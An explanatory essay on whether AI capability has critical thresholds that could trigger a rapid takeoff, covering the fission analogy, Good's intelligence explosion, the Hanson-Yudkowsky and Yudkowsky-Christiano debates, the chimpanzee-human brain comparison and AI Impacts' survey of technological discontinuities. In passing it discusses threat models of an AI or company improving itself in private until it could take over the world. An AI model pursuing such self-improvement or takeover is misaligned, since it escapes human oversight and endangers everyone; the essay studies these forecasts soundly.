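# Critical thresholds in AI capability and the prospect of a rapid takeoff

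## What a capability threshold is and why one might matter for AI

In writing about artificial intelligence, a capability threshold is a level of ability past which small further gains have far larger consequences than the gains before them. People who expect such a threshold argue that AI may improve at a steady, measurable pace for years and then, after some point, improve very quickly. Many authors suspect this point will come when AI systems can program and do research about as well as the people who build them, because the systems could then do the work of improving AI.

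In a threshold effect, a small, smooth change in a cause produces a large change in the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, explain the idea in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer the title's question with "Probably." They grant that AI progress looks incremental on some charts, but deny that this makes the results modest.

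### The fission example

Their example is nuclear fission. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape, and others hit more uranium atoms and split them. The neutron multiplication factor, or k, is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another split.

If k is 0.99, one neutron leads to 0.99 neutrons in the next generation, about 0.98 in the one after that, and so on. The series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, so the reaction dies out after roughly 100 neutrons in all. If k is 1.01, each starting neutron leads to 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000, neutrons after 1,000 generations, and the number is still growing. The neutrons in the second reaction are no more energetic than those in the first, and the outcomes differ only because of a two percent difference in k.

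Yudkowsky had already used the example in 2008, in a blog post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built a pile from alternate layers of graphite and uranium. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. With layer 57 in place, the team drew out the last control rod in steps, and each time the radiation rose and then levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and the radiation kept rising. The pile now had a k of 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, so the intensity doubled fourteen times, growing by a factor of about 16,000. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* (If Anyone Builds It) describes a pile below the threshold as just "a warm pile of bricks".

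Feedback matters below the threshold too. At a k of 0.5, each neutron that enters the pile from outside leads to two in total, and at 0.9 it leads to ten. AI that gives its builders some help can likewise multiply the effect of new staff and chips, but progress still depends on their arrival. Crossing the threshold also doesn't determine how fast growth will be. Fermi's figures imply about 1,150 generations per doubling, so each generation took about a tenth of a second. In AI, a generation is the time from one improvement to the next one that builds on it. If that takes months, progress could look unremarkable for a long time even above the threshold.

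Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact. A nuclear pile repeats the same event, but a program cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to find a new one each time. The multiplication factor of AI research can therefore fall as the easy discoveries run out or rise as better tools arrive. Fermi could also calculate where his threshold lay, whereas *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are or how close present systems have come to them.

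### Thresholds in ability, in usefulness and in feedback

Writers on AI use the word "threshold" for quite different events, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A system crosses a threshold in ability when it can reliably do something it previously could not do, or did only by luck. Yudkowsky and Soares take the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a sign that intelligence has at least one such threshold. They also suggest that something might "click" in AI once it gains a missing piece, and their candidates include long-term memory and the ability to keep learning.

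An AI system crosses a threshold in usefulness when it becomes good enough to replace a worker, though its ability may rise smoothly through that point. Suppose a system does 95 percent of a job correctly, and someone has to check all of its work to find the errors. The employer saves little. If accuracy rises a few more points, the checking may no longer be worth the cost. There is rarely a single threshold, however. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), which collects terms from 28 publications, includes three milestones from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. AI reaches adequacy in a sector when it can just barely keep the sector producing with no humans in it. It reaches parity when losing the AI systems would slow the sector more than losing all the humans would, and supremacy when removing the humans would raise productivity.

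A threshold in feedback is the counterpart of k = 1: each improvement in AI causes, on average, more than one further improvement.

Much of the argument about AI research concerns whether crossing the threshold in usefulness also means crossing the threshold in feedback. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whom Cunningham quotes, called AI that can substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company "a critical threshold" and hypothesized that a runaway loop would follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the two thresholds separately. It defines "R&D automatability" as the point at which AI, on its own and at equal cost, can make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers. Companies might still employ people at that stage, because new methods spread slowly or because regulation requires it.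 Progress might also still slow down if each discovery makes the next one harder. A feedback loop could in principle pass its threshold with people still inside it, because the threshold depends on the strength of the loop as a whole.

### Speed, continuity and date

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and the shorter the period, the faster the takeoff. In 2018, the researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Even a slow takeoff would involve much faster growth than the world economy has had recently. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, whereas the economist Robin Hanson estimated in 2008 that the world economy was doubling about every 15 years.

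Whether progress is continuous is a separate question from how fast it is. A discontinuity is a jump in a measured quantity far above what its earlier trend predicted, and its size is often given in years of progress at the old rate. Bacteria that double every hour grow fast without such a jump. If Anyone Builds It notes that the colony takes a day or two to become visible and then only hours to coat the dish. A jump can also happen without sustained fast growth, as when a laboratory finds a method worth five years of ordinary progress, applies it in a month, and then returns to its former pace. People confuse fast growth with discontinuity partly because they check infrequently, so bacteria observed once a day seem to have jumped.

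A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Someone may expect AI to reach that level in 2050 and then take off within weeks, or to reach it next year and take off over decades. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is fatal at either speed. Speed still matters to them because a fast takeoff would leave less time to respond once the danger is obvious, and they see this as a reason to act before AI matches people at every mental task.

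### AI research and two measures of ability

Whether human-level programming could be the decisive threshold depends on how much of AI research is programming. AI research here means all the work of making AI systems better: ideas, programming, experiments, data and training. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes this work as mostly the pursuit of small gains. Staff optimise complicated software, design and test experiments on how to train models, adjust the training data and build user interfaces. The essay treats much of this as reducible to software engineering, so automating programming would affect a large part of AI research. Choosing what to investigate, and persuading managers to allocate scarce computing power to it, look much harder to automate.

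The essay imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for gains within existing methods and 200 investigate new ones. Automated assistants might find many gains that the 800 had overlooked. But if the humans had already found most of them, a tenfold increase in researchers could raise the yearly gain by as little as a fifth. For the 200, the outcome depends on how many good directions remain and how many of those need new data from the physical world. All these numbers are invented, but the example shows why the number of automated researchers is a poor guide to the pace of progress.

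These gains are largely in algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level of ability. One simple measure, from Cunningham and colleagues, is the training time needed to match the prediction accuracy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. In their model, research staff, AI systems and computing power for experiments produce algorithmic efficiency, which then combines with data and computing power for training to produce ability.

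Two measures of that ability recur throughout the debate. The first is the time horizon, from METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. A system with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the system itself takes. The second is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score. Cunningham and colleagues mention both measures and warn that both have flaws.

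Neither the time horizon nor the ECI directly measures usefulness or feedback. A laboratory's systems could improve steadily on both scales while the help they give to research goes from slight to decisive. Runaway feedback would make scores rise faster, but only once it was under way, and perhaps not on both scales at once, because a doubling of the time horizon can be expressed in hours, while an ECI point has no natural unit.

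### From Turing and Good to the present debate

Before there was a theory of self-improving machines, Turing (1950) compared most human minds to atomic piles below critical size. An idea from outside prompts, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a few minds were supercritical and could develop a whole theory from one suggestion. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical too, and described his remarks on the subject as "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments.

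In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later authors usually date it to 1965), the statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

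The definition implies that the machine could design better machines, but not that an explosion would follow. If each machine designs a better successor but the gains halve every time, from ten points to five to two and a half, then every machine improves on the last, yet the total gain never exceeds twenty points. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection in economic terms, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input limits the loop. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers had stated the kind of premise that would complete the argument, a "proportionality thesis" under which increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Whether that thesis holds is an empirical question, and Good offered no evidence on it in the passage.

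Yudkowsky gave the process its usual name, recursive self-improvement. In 2007 he described a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself, which would then improve itself recursively. In the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he recast Good's paragraph as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind can become when its output is used to improve it.

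He debated Hanson in late 2008, between those two works. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use a set of tools to improve those same tools, in private, until it can take over the world. He pointed out that sets of tools have often improved one another, but that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted at most three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. His real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson argued that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should fare differently.

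Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own further improvement. Engelbart's mouse did not make him much better at inventing, but an AI system that learned to do AI theory would be working on its own ability to invent, and Yudkowsky expected a discontinuity at that point. He also complained that economists ignore where discoveries come from, but withdrew the remark after Hanson and another commenter pointed him to the literature on endogenous growth, which studies this. He and Hanson did not settle their main disagreement, which comes down to whether AI research behaves like other research.

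### What "recursive self-improvement" means

Cunningham's collection shows that most terms in this field are coined once and never used again. Many authors use "recursive self-improvement", but they mean different things by it. In a METR research note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who both helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, sort these meanings by how strongly AI ability must feed back into AI improvement. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to produce growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, writing for the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, apply it only to a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

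Clark later distinguished that "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound. An online post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, makes a different distinction. In "easy" self-improvement, AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems. In the "hard" kind, a system rebuilds itself in a new form that keeps the same memories and goals.

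Whether recursive self-improvement has already happened depends on the definition. On the loosest one, it began long ago, and nearly every technology has some of it. Favaro and Clark use a stricter definition and said that it had not been met by June 2026. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has occurred there.

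For this reason the economists keep the term out of their technical work, though it appears in their title. They ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. This is a stricter test than the one Fermi's pile met. The pile's reaction doubled every two minutes, which is a constant growth rate, whereas self-sustaining acceleration requires the growth rate itself to rise. In their simplest model, this happens when a one percent increase in algorithmic efficiency speeds up further gains by more than one percent.

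An intelligence explosion, in the broad sense, is very rapid growth of AI ability driven by AI improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues use a narrower, mathematical sense, in which ability reaches infinity in finite time. For example, if ability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No physical system can follow such a curve to its end. Growth rates can also rise without limit while ability stays finite at every date, or acceleration can sustain itself for a time and then run into a bottleneck. Of the links in this feedback loop, Whitfill and Cunningham are least certain about how much an increase in AI models' ability would speed up algorithmic progress.

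## Does the gap between chimpanzees and humans show a threshold in intelligence?

Anyone who expects a threshold in AI needs some reason to think that intelligence has thresholds at all, and the reason people give most often is the human species. Chimpanzees, our closest living relatives, use sticks to fish for termites. Humans have landed on the moon. The argument from this contrast has three premises:

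1. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and otherwise much like it.
2. It reached that size in small steps, over a period that is short by evolutionary standards.
3. Humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that modest growth in an intelligent system can carry it past a point where its achievements multiply. They add in *If Anyone Builds It* that this can probably happen with AI if it can happen with humans.

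Yudkowsky had argued from the same facts in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, but there he thought brain size "tells us very little". He reasoned that organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early member of the human lineage, had been enough to produce a human, evolution would have done so much sooner. He concluded that most of the difference lies in the brain's algorithms, meaning how it processes information. His later account with Soares gives size the larger role and describes the human brain as a slightly upgraded version of the same hardware. The distinction matters for AI because a laboratory can buy more computing power, but someone has to discover a better algorithm.

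### How different the two brains are

The first premise is well supported. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012) that our brain is roughly an enlarged version of another primate's. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, it has the mass expected from its number of neurons. The cortex, the folded outer layer, also has the share of those neurons expected in a primate.

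Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, but only about two and a half times as many in the cortex. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* reports about 86 billion neurons in humans, against an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas. When Herculano-Houzel and Mariana Gabi published *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016), Herculano-Houzel gave the number of cortical neurons as 16 billion in humans, 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees.

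These figures are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify the figure of 86 billion and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. For the human cortex, *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Even the highest of these is only about three and a half times the chimpanzee figure, so the argument still holds.

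Brain size alone cannot determine intelligence, because an African elephant's brain is about three times as large as a human's. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in one elephant brain. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, possibly because of the elephant's specialised senses and movements. The rest of the brain, including the cortex, had about 6 billion, no more than a chimpanzee has in its cortex alone.

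Yudkowsky and Soares allow for one difference in layout, a more developed prefrontal cortex, the front region of the brain usually associated with planning. Researchers disagree about this difference. Gabi and Herculano-Houzel compared humans with seven other primates and found about 8 percent of cortical neurons in the prefrontal region in all of them, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites much older measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, who found that the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30 percent of the neocortex in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees. The two findings may both be right, because the first is a share of neurons and the second is a share of the neocortex as a whole. But only Brodmann's comparison includes chimpanzees, since the seven primates in the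 other study were monkeys and a galago, not apes.

Neuron counts also leave out wiring. The anthropologist Ralph Holloway, cited in *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution*, thinks reorganisation mattered at least as much as growth. The same article describes a type of large spindle-shaped neuron that is much more numerous in humans than in apes, in brain areas involved in decisions under uncertainty. But *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the human brain's size and structure mainly to one change in development, in which the fast growth of the fetal brain continues into early infancy because a few regulators changed their activity. This is the kind of small change the threshold argument needs, though it doesn't show that growth alone made humans intelligent.

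### What the pace of evolution implies

Brain growth is also evidence about the returns to extra thinking, whether or not there was a threshold. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same work on 19 percent. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour the saving, and brains would shrink. Instead, the brains of hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) grew. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. He also infers that human intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware, but he does not claim to know how much ability each extra neuron added.

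Yudkowsky also sees no sign that each further improvement took evolution longer than the last. One could object that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger over time, which would have kept progress steady even as improvements became much harder. Yudkowsky answers with a result from population genetics. In a population of size N, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to every member, and doing so takes 2 ln(N)/s generations on average. With 10,000 individuals, a mutation with a 1 percent advantage has a 2 percent chance of spreading and needs about 1,800 generations. With a 0.1 percent advantage, the chance falls to 0.2 percent and the time rises to about 18,000 generations. So if each improvement to the brain had brought only a tiny benefit, the brain's evolution would nearly have stopped.

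This puts a lower limit on how much each mutation helped its bearers reproduce, not on how much more intelligent it made them. Yudkowsky grants that sexual selection, for instance, could have made small gains in intelligence unusually helpful for reproduction. But if selection on brains did intensify greatly, he writes, the human lead may reflect a great deal of optimisation with ordinary returns. The short time between apes and humans would then be poor evidence of a threshold.

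### Language and accumulated culture

The third premise compares the achievements of whole societies, and these achievements grew large only recently. *Chimpanzee material culture* calls the technological gap between chimpanzees and human hunter-gatherers "surprisingly narrow", at least for getting food. People with modern anatomy lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. Hanson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, roughly dates the first humans to 2 million years ago, farming to 10,000 years ago and industry to 200 years ago. A larger brain was therefore not sufficient for the moon landing, though it may have been necessary.

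Many researchers think culture explains the gap. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their dominance more to knowledge accumulated over generations than to individual intelligence. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues gave the same tests to apes and small children. Chimpanzees did nearly as well as the children at handling physical objects but far worse at learning from others. The children had already spent a couple of years among talking adults, so the tests cannot cleanly separate inborn ability from the effects of upbringing.

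Culture can also have a threshold. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, describes one in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), drawing on experiments by Lewis and Laland. If each learner in a chain has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the first mistake comes on the tenth attempt, on average. At 95 percent it comes on the twentieth, and at 99 percent on the hundredth. The same arithmetic applies to a nuclear pile just below its threshold. A slight improvement in memory or attention could therefore make skills last much longer, perhaps long enough for people to add to them faster than they forget them.

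Henrich's explanation is compatible with a threshold, but places it in the group instead of the individual brain. That makes it less certain that the jump could happen again, since a species may learn to accumulate knowledge only once. Yudkowsky doubts that going from sharing nothing to sharing one percent of what each mind knows brings most of the benefit, with little left to gain from better sharing. This is partly because the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing had. He believes that hominids crossed qualitative thresholds, but not that so young a species is already 99 percent of the way past them. AI systems might be able to copy skills to one another perfectly, which would let them share far more than people can by talking.

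It may no longer be possible to tell which human trait mattered first. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that genes kept evolving for roughly ten thousand generations in an environment that culture had already changed. Children's unusual capacity to absorb knowledge, for example, could be a result of the breakthrough rather than its cause.

### Christiano's reply

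In 2018 Paul Christiano accepted nearly all of these facts but rejected the conclusion. He argued that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that were good at surviving and reproducing, and that designing technology or doing science contributed little to that. Passing on knowledge helps a group much more than it helps the teacher, but selection acts mainly on individuals. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could therefore go unused for millions of years. Once selection began to reward such abilities, they could improve quickly. AI developers aim for useful systems from the start, so Christiano expects them to find the simple changes early and usefulness to rise more steadily.

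AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* takes the same view and argues that deliberate selection for human-like success should be able to produce a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain that is like a human but somewhat less capable. On this account, no such creature exists in nature because nothing selected for one.

Christiano also set a limit on how much the comparison can prove. If his story is true, a sudden human lead is unsurprising even if intelligence has no special tendency to jump. So for someone who gave the story a 25 percent chance before considering chimpanzees, the lead can be at most four times as likely if intelligence tends to jump as if it doesn't. At a prior of 2 percent the limit would be fifty times, so the limit depends a good deal on how plausible the story is on its own.

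Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the reply. Yudkowsky thought that stories which explain away the few awkward data points often deserve a low prior. He also objected that Christiano had overlooked what the human case shows about possible designs. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people produced brains that could later build nuclear plants. Chimpanzees, he wrote, have "95% of the brain tech (at least), but not 10% of the environmental impact." He argued that since natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must open up many fields at once. Evolution found that addition without selecting for technology, and AI developers might find something similar.

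He conceded that ability should follow a somewhat different curve when developers aim for generality, and he found it "very plausibly true" that AI would first become general in a form weaker than a human. But he denied that this guarantees several years between the first such system and a far stronger one.

Christiano's reply also depends on AI developers being better than evolution at spotting simple improvements. Ngo put only a 30 percent probability on the claim that they will continually pursue every simple yet powerful change. For example, the field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave most of the design to an optimisation procedure, which adjusts a network's parameters in ways they don't fully understand. If they train systems on whatever is easy to measure and hope that broader abilities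 follow, they may miss simple improvements for much the same reasons evolution did. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* argues that simple changes very likely existed, since humans evolved, and that the real dispute is whether AI developers would miss the equivalent ones.

Ngo gave what he called very rough probabilities to three explanations for why no other species has a culture like ours. He gave 45 percent to the one closest to Christiano's, that evolution did not directly select for cultural skills. He gave 40 percent to such skills being of little use without near-human general and social abilities, and 15 percent to their being too complex to evolve without those abilities. Either of the last two explanations would make fast progress in AI more likely, because an ability could become valuable, or easy to add, only after others were in place.

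AI Impacts finds the evolutionary argument weak, especially because large jumps are rare in technology generally, but lists what could make it compelling. It would want evidence that individual humans far outdo apes on particular mental abilities, and that evolution was at least indirectly selecting for those abilities. It would also want to know how much of human success comes from individual ability rather than shared innovations, and how brain size relates to specific skills. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured intelligence among humans, which childhood nutrition and other factors may partly explain.

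The two men also interpret the long delay before farming and industry differently. Christiano expects a new process to overtake an old one at about the time the two are equally fast. Culture would then have changed human life no faster than genes did at first, and become much faster only later. Yudkowsky asked when in hominid history cultural and genetic change had ever been equally fast. He sees the 10,000 years from the first farms to the first AI systems as an instant on an evolutionary timescale. That period is 0.2 percent of the five million years he allows for hominid evolution, and the same share of a 70-year research effort would be about seven weeks. But it is also about 400 human generations, and hominid history does not show which of these timescales applies to AI research.

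### What carries over to AI systems

Language models learn from text written by people, so they start with some grasp of language and science, two of the abilities hominids took longest to acquire. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that these may not be thresholds for AI. Pope goes further in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, arguing that humans advanced so quickly because they escaped a limit on other species, in which most of what an animal learns dies with it. Pope sees no equivalent limit in AI training, and so no reason to expect an equivalent jump.

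Something like it may still exist in how people use AI systems. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so what it discovers on one task is lost unless the system keeps notes or its developers train it again. Such a model can draw on human culture but has only a limited ability to build on its own experience. This makes it plausible that long-term memory and continual learning are missing pieces, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggested.

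In 2021 Yudkowsky illustrated how a single missing ability might separate chimpanzees from humans. He supposed that chimpanzees already have perception, a stock of concepts, and memory for events and skills, and that adding some capacity for reflection makes a human. The effect can be large when a task needs every ability. For example, a project might fail if any one of ten abilities fails. If nine are 99 percent reliable and the tenth is 5 percent reliable, the project succeeds less than 5 percent of the time. Raising the tenth to 99 percent increases the success rate to 90 percent.

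The arithmetic explains a large gain but not a sudden one. If the tenth ability improves a little each year, so does the project's chance of success. Developers can also see a weakness and work on it, as Christiano would expect. And people can make up for what an AI system lacks, for example by keeping its records. An animal, Ngo notes, has to survive on its own abilities. AI can therefore become useful before it has every ability it needs, so the last one adds less.

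Brain size doesn't translate neatly into AI terms either. If Anyone Builds It notes that GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-3 had 175 billion and GPT-4, by an unofficial estimate, 1.8 trillion. That thousandfold increase over four years equals the ratio between human and chimpanzee brain sizes applied five to six times over. The models improved greatly, and Yudkowsky thought many abilities seemed to "click" at once in GPT-3, but they did not reach human generality. AI Impacts adds that if more hardware reliably brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time AI neared human level. A new idea could still cause a jump. If better algorithms make hardware more valuable, as Yudkowsky thinks they did in hominids, an idea that arrives when computing power is plentiful could have a much larger effect than it would have had earlier.

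Hominid history shows that a threshold is possible, since at least one intelligent lineage passed a point after which its achievements multiplied, whether because of its brains or its culture. It doesn't show where such a point would lie for AI, because AI systems acquire abilities in a different order. In 2021 OpenAI's Codex could write computer programs, which no primate could do when it first began to reason abstractly, yet Yudkowsky considered the language models of that time less deeply general than a chimpanzee. AI development therefore has no chimpanzee stage from which to count the remaining steps. The difficulty of the crossing is also hard to judge from a single success, because only a species that had made it could ask the question.

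## How often technologies have jumped ahead of trend

Human evolution is a single case, and nobody was directing it. Technology offers many cases, and most came from people trying to improve something, as AI developers are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015; results page last substantially revised in 2020) spent several years looking for discontinuities among them.

### Measuring a jump in years

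AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how its researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that may have jumped ahead of trend. Some came from readers hoping for a cash reward, and others from an online search for graphs showing abrupt change. For each suggestion, the researchers looked for a quantity with a usable historical record, such as the cotton a worker could gin in a day, and judged whether its past growth was closer to linear or exponential. They then calculated how long the old trend would have taken to reach each new record.

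Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts counts discontinuities of at least ten years and calls those of at least a hundred "large". Under this definition, there is no discontinuity if a field makes no progress for a century and then gains a century's worth of progress, at the old rate, in a day.

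Nuclear weapons produced the largest clear jump since the pyramids. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rates each explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. Early gunpowder scores about 0.5, and hexanitrobenzene, the best explosive of 1942, scores 1.85. Power per weight therefore rose by a factor of 3.7 in 1,142 years, doubling about every 605 years. The Fat Man bomb of 1945 scores about 4,500, which is 2,400 times as high as hexanitrobenzene. Those 11.2 doublings took three years, compared with about 6,800 years at the old rate.

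The figure depends heavily on the shape of the earlier trend. If that trend was linear, the same jump equals nearly four million years of progress, because explosives had improved so little over a millennium.

Whether a technology jumped ahead of trend also depends on the measure. In 2014 dollars, an additional atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 1946, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920. The first nine bombs averaged about $111,000 per ton when the Manhattan Project's factories are included. These estimates are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, let alone a jump.

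In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015), one of the investigation's main authors, guessed that the jump was so large because nuclei store so much energy. A given mass stores about a hundred thousand times as much energy in nuclear form as in chemical form, with a wide gap between the two ranges. On this account, the chain reaction allowed the energy to be released, but a chain reaction in a weak fuel would have produced a much smaller jump.

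Physics alone didn't determine when the atomic bomb arrived. In the comments on the online post *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one reader points out that a usable bomb first required far more uranium and plutonium than anyone was producing. Another objects that people can explain away any historical leap by choosing the metric and time window to suit their story.

### The ten large jumps

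AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, for a total of 88 such jumps. Most of these jumps are hard to interpret because the earlier record is short or erratic. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that also clearly broke with the earlier trend.

| Event | Date | Record | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
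| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1850s | Largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 1,300 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Highest altitude of a man-made object | about 230 |
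| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | about 130 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 6,800 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | about 140 |

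The average trend had about a one in a thousand chance of a large, clear jump in any given year, but these jumps account for an average of 14 percent of a trend's total progress. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends where someone suspected a jump. They offer their counts only as a loose upper bound. They left out metrics that would jump for trivial reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, but even sensible metrics overlap. For example, four of the ten events set records for crossing the Atlantic.

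The nonstop transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how smooth progress can produce a jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that aeroplanes were gradually gaining speed and range, but could not compete for the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 reached about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. By the time aircraft had the range, they were about four times as fast as the best liner, so sixteen years of gains in aircraft speed entered the record at once.

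Ballistic missiles also brought a jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. A missile needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to make the crossing, far above what any aeroplane of the 1950s could reach. Grace thinks that anyone comparing the trends in rocket and aeroplane speeds could have predicted the jump.

Other jumps had more to do with demand than with technology. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and apparently never filled its holds. The Paris Gun sacrificed payload and accuracy for range, possibly because the German army mainly wanted to frighten Parisians. Features that are not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, against 0.7 for everything else. Six trends roughly measured how well a product did its job, and none of them had a large jump. Six is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that people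 smooth out progress in what they care about most.

### Christiano's argument from slightly worse versions

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) applied this idea to AI. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so someone will build the worse version first. If the finished technology is enormously valuable, the worse version will already be worth a lot, and people will have invested in it. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI system that could take over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for a less capable system that could still transform the world. With so many people looking for intermediate gains, few large ones should remain for a single laboratory to find all at once.

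AI Impacts uses similar reasoning against several arguments for a jump near human-level AI. One is that the owner of the first human-level system could immediately make thousands of copies. The group answers that this is true of all software, and that a new audio player, for example, usually replaces a slightly worse one that everybody already has.

Another argument for a jump is that a machine must match people at every part of a job before it can replace them, and by then will far exceed them at some parts. For example, a car that can drive safely in all conditions may be much better than a human at noticing bicycles. But employers can usually combine people and machines long before that point. Some people suspect that intelligence depends on a single simple algorithm, whose discovery would cause a sudden jump in capability. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things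 without causing many discontinuities. It would take the argument more seriously if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, and if simple inventions turned out to cause jumps.

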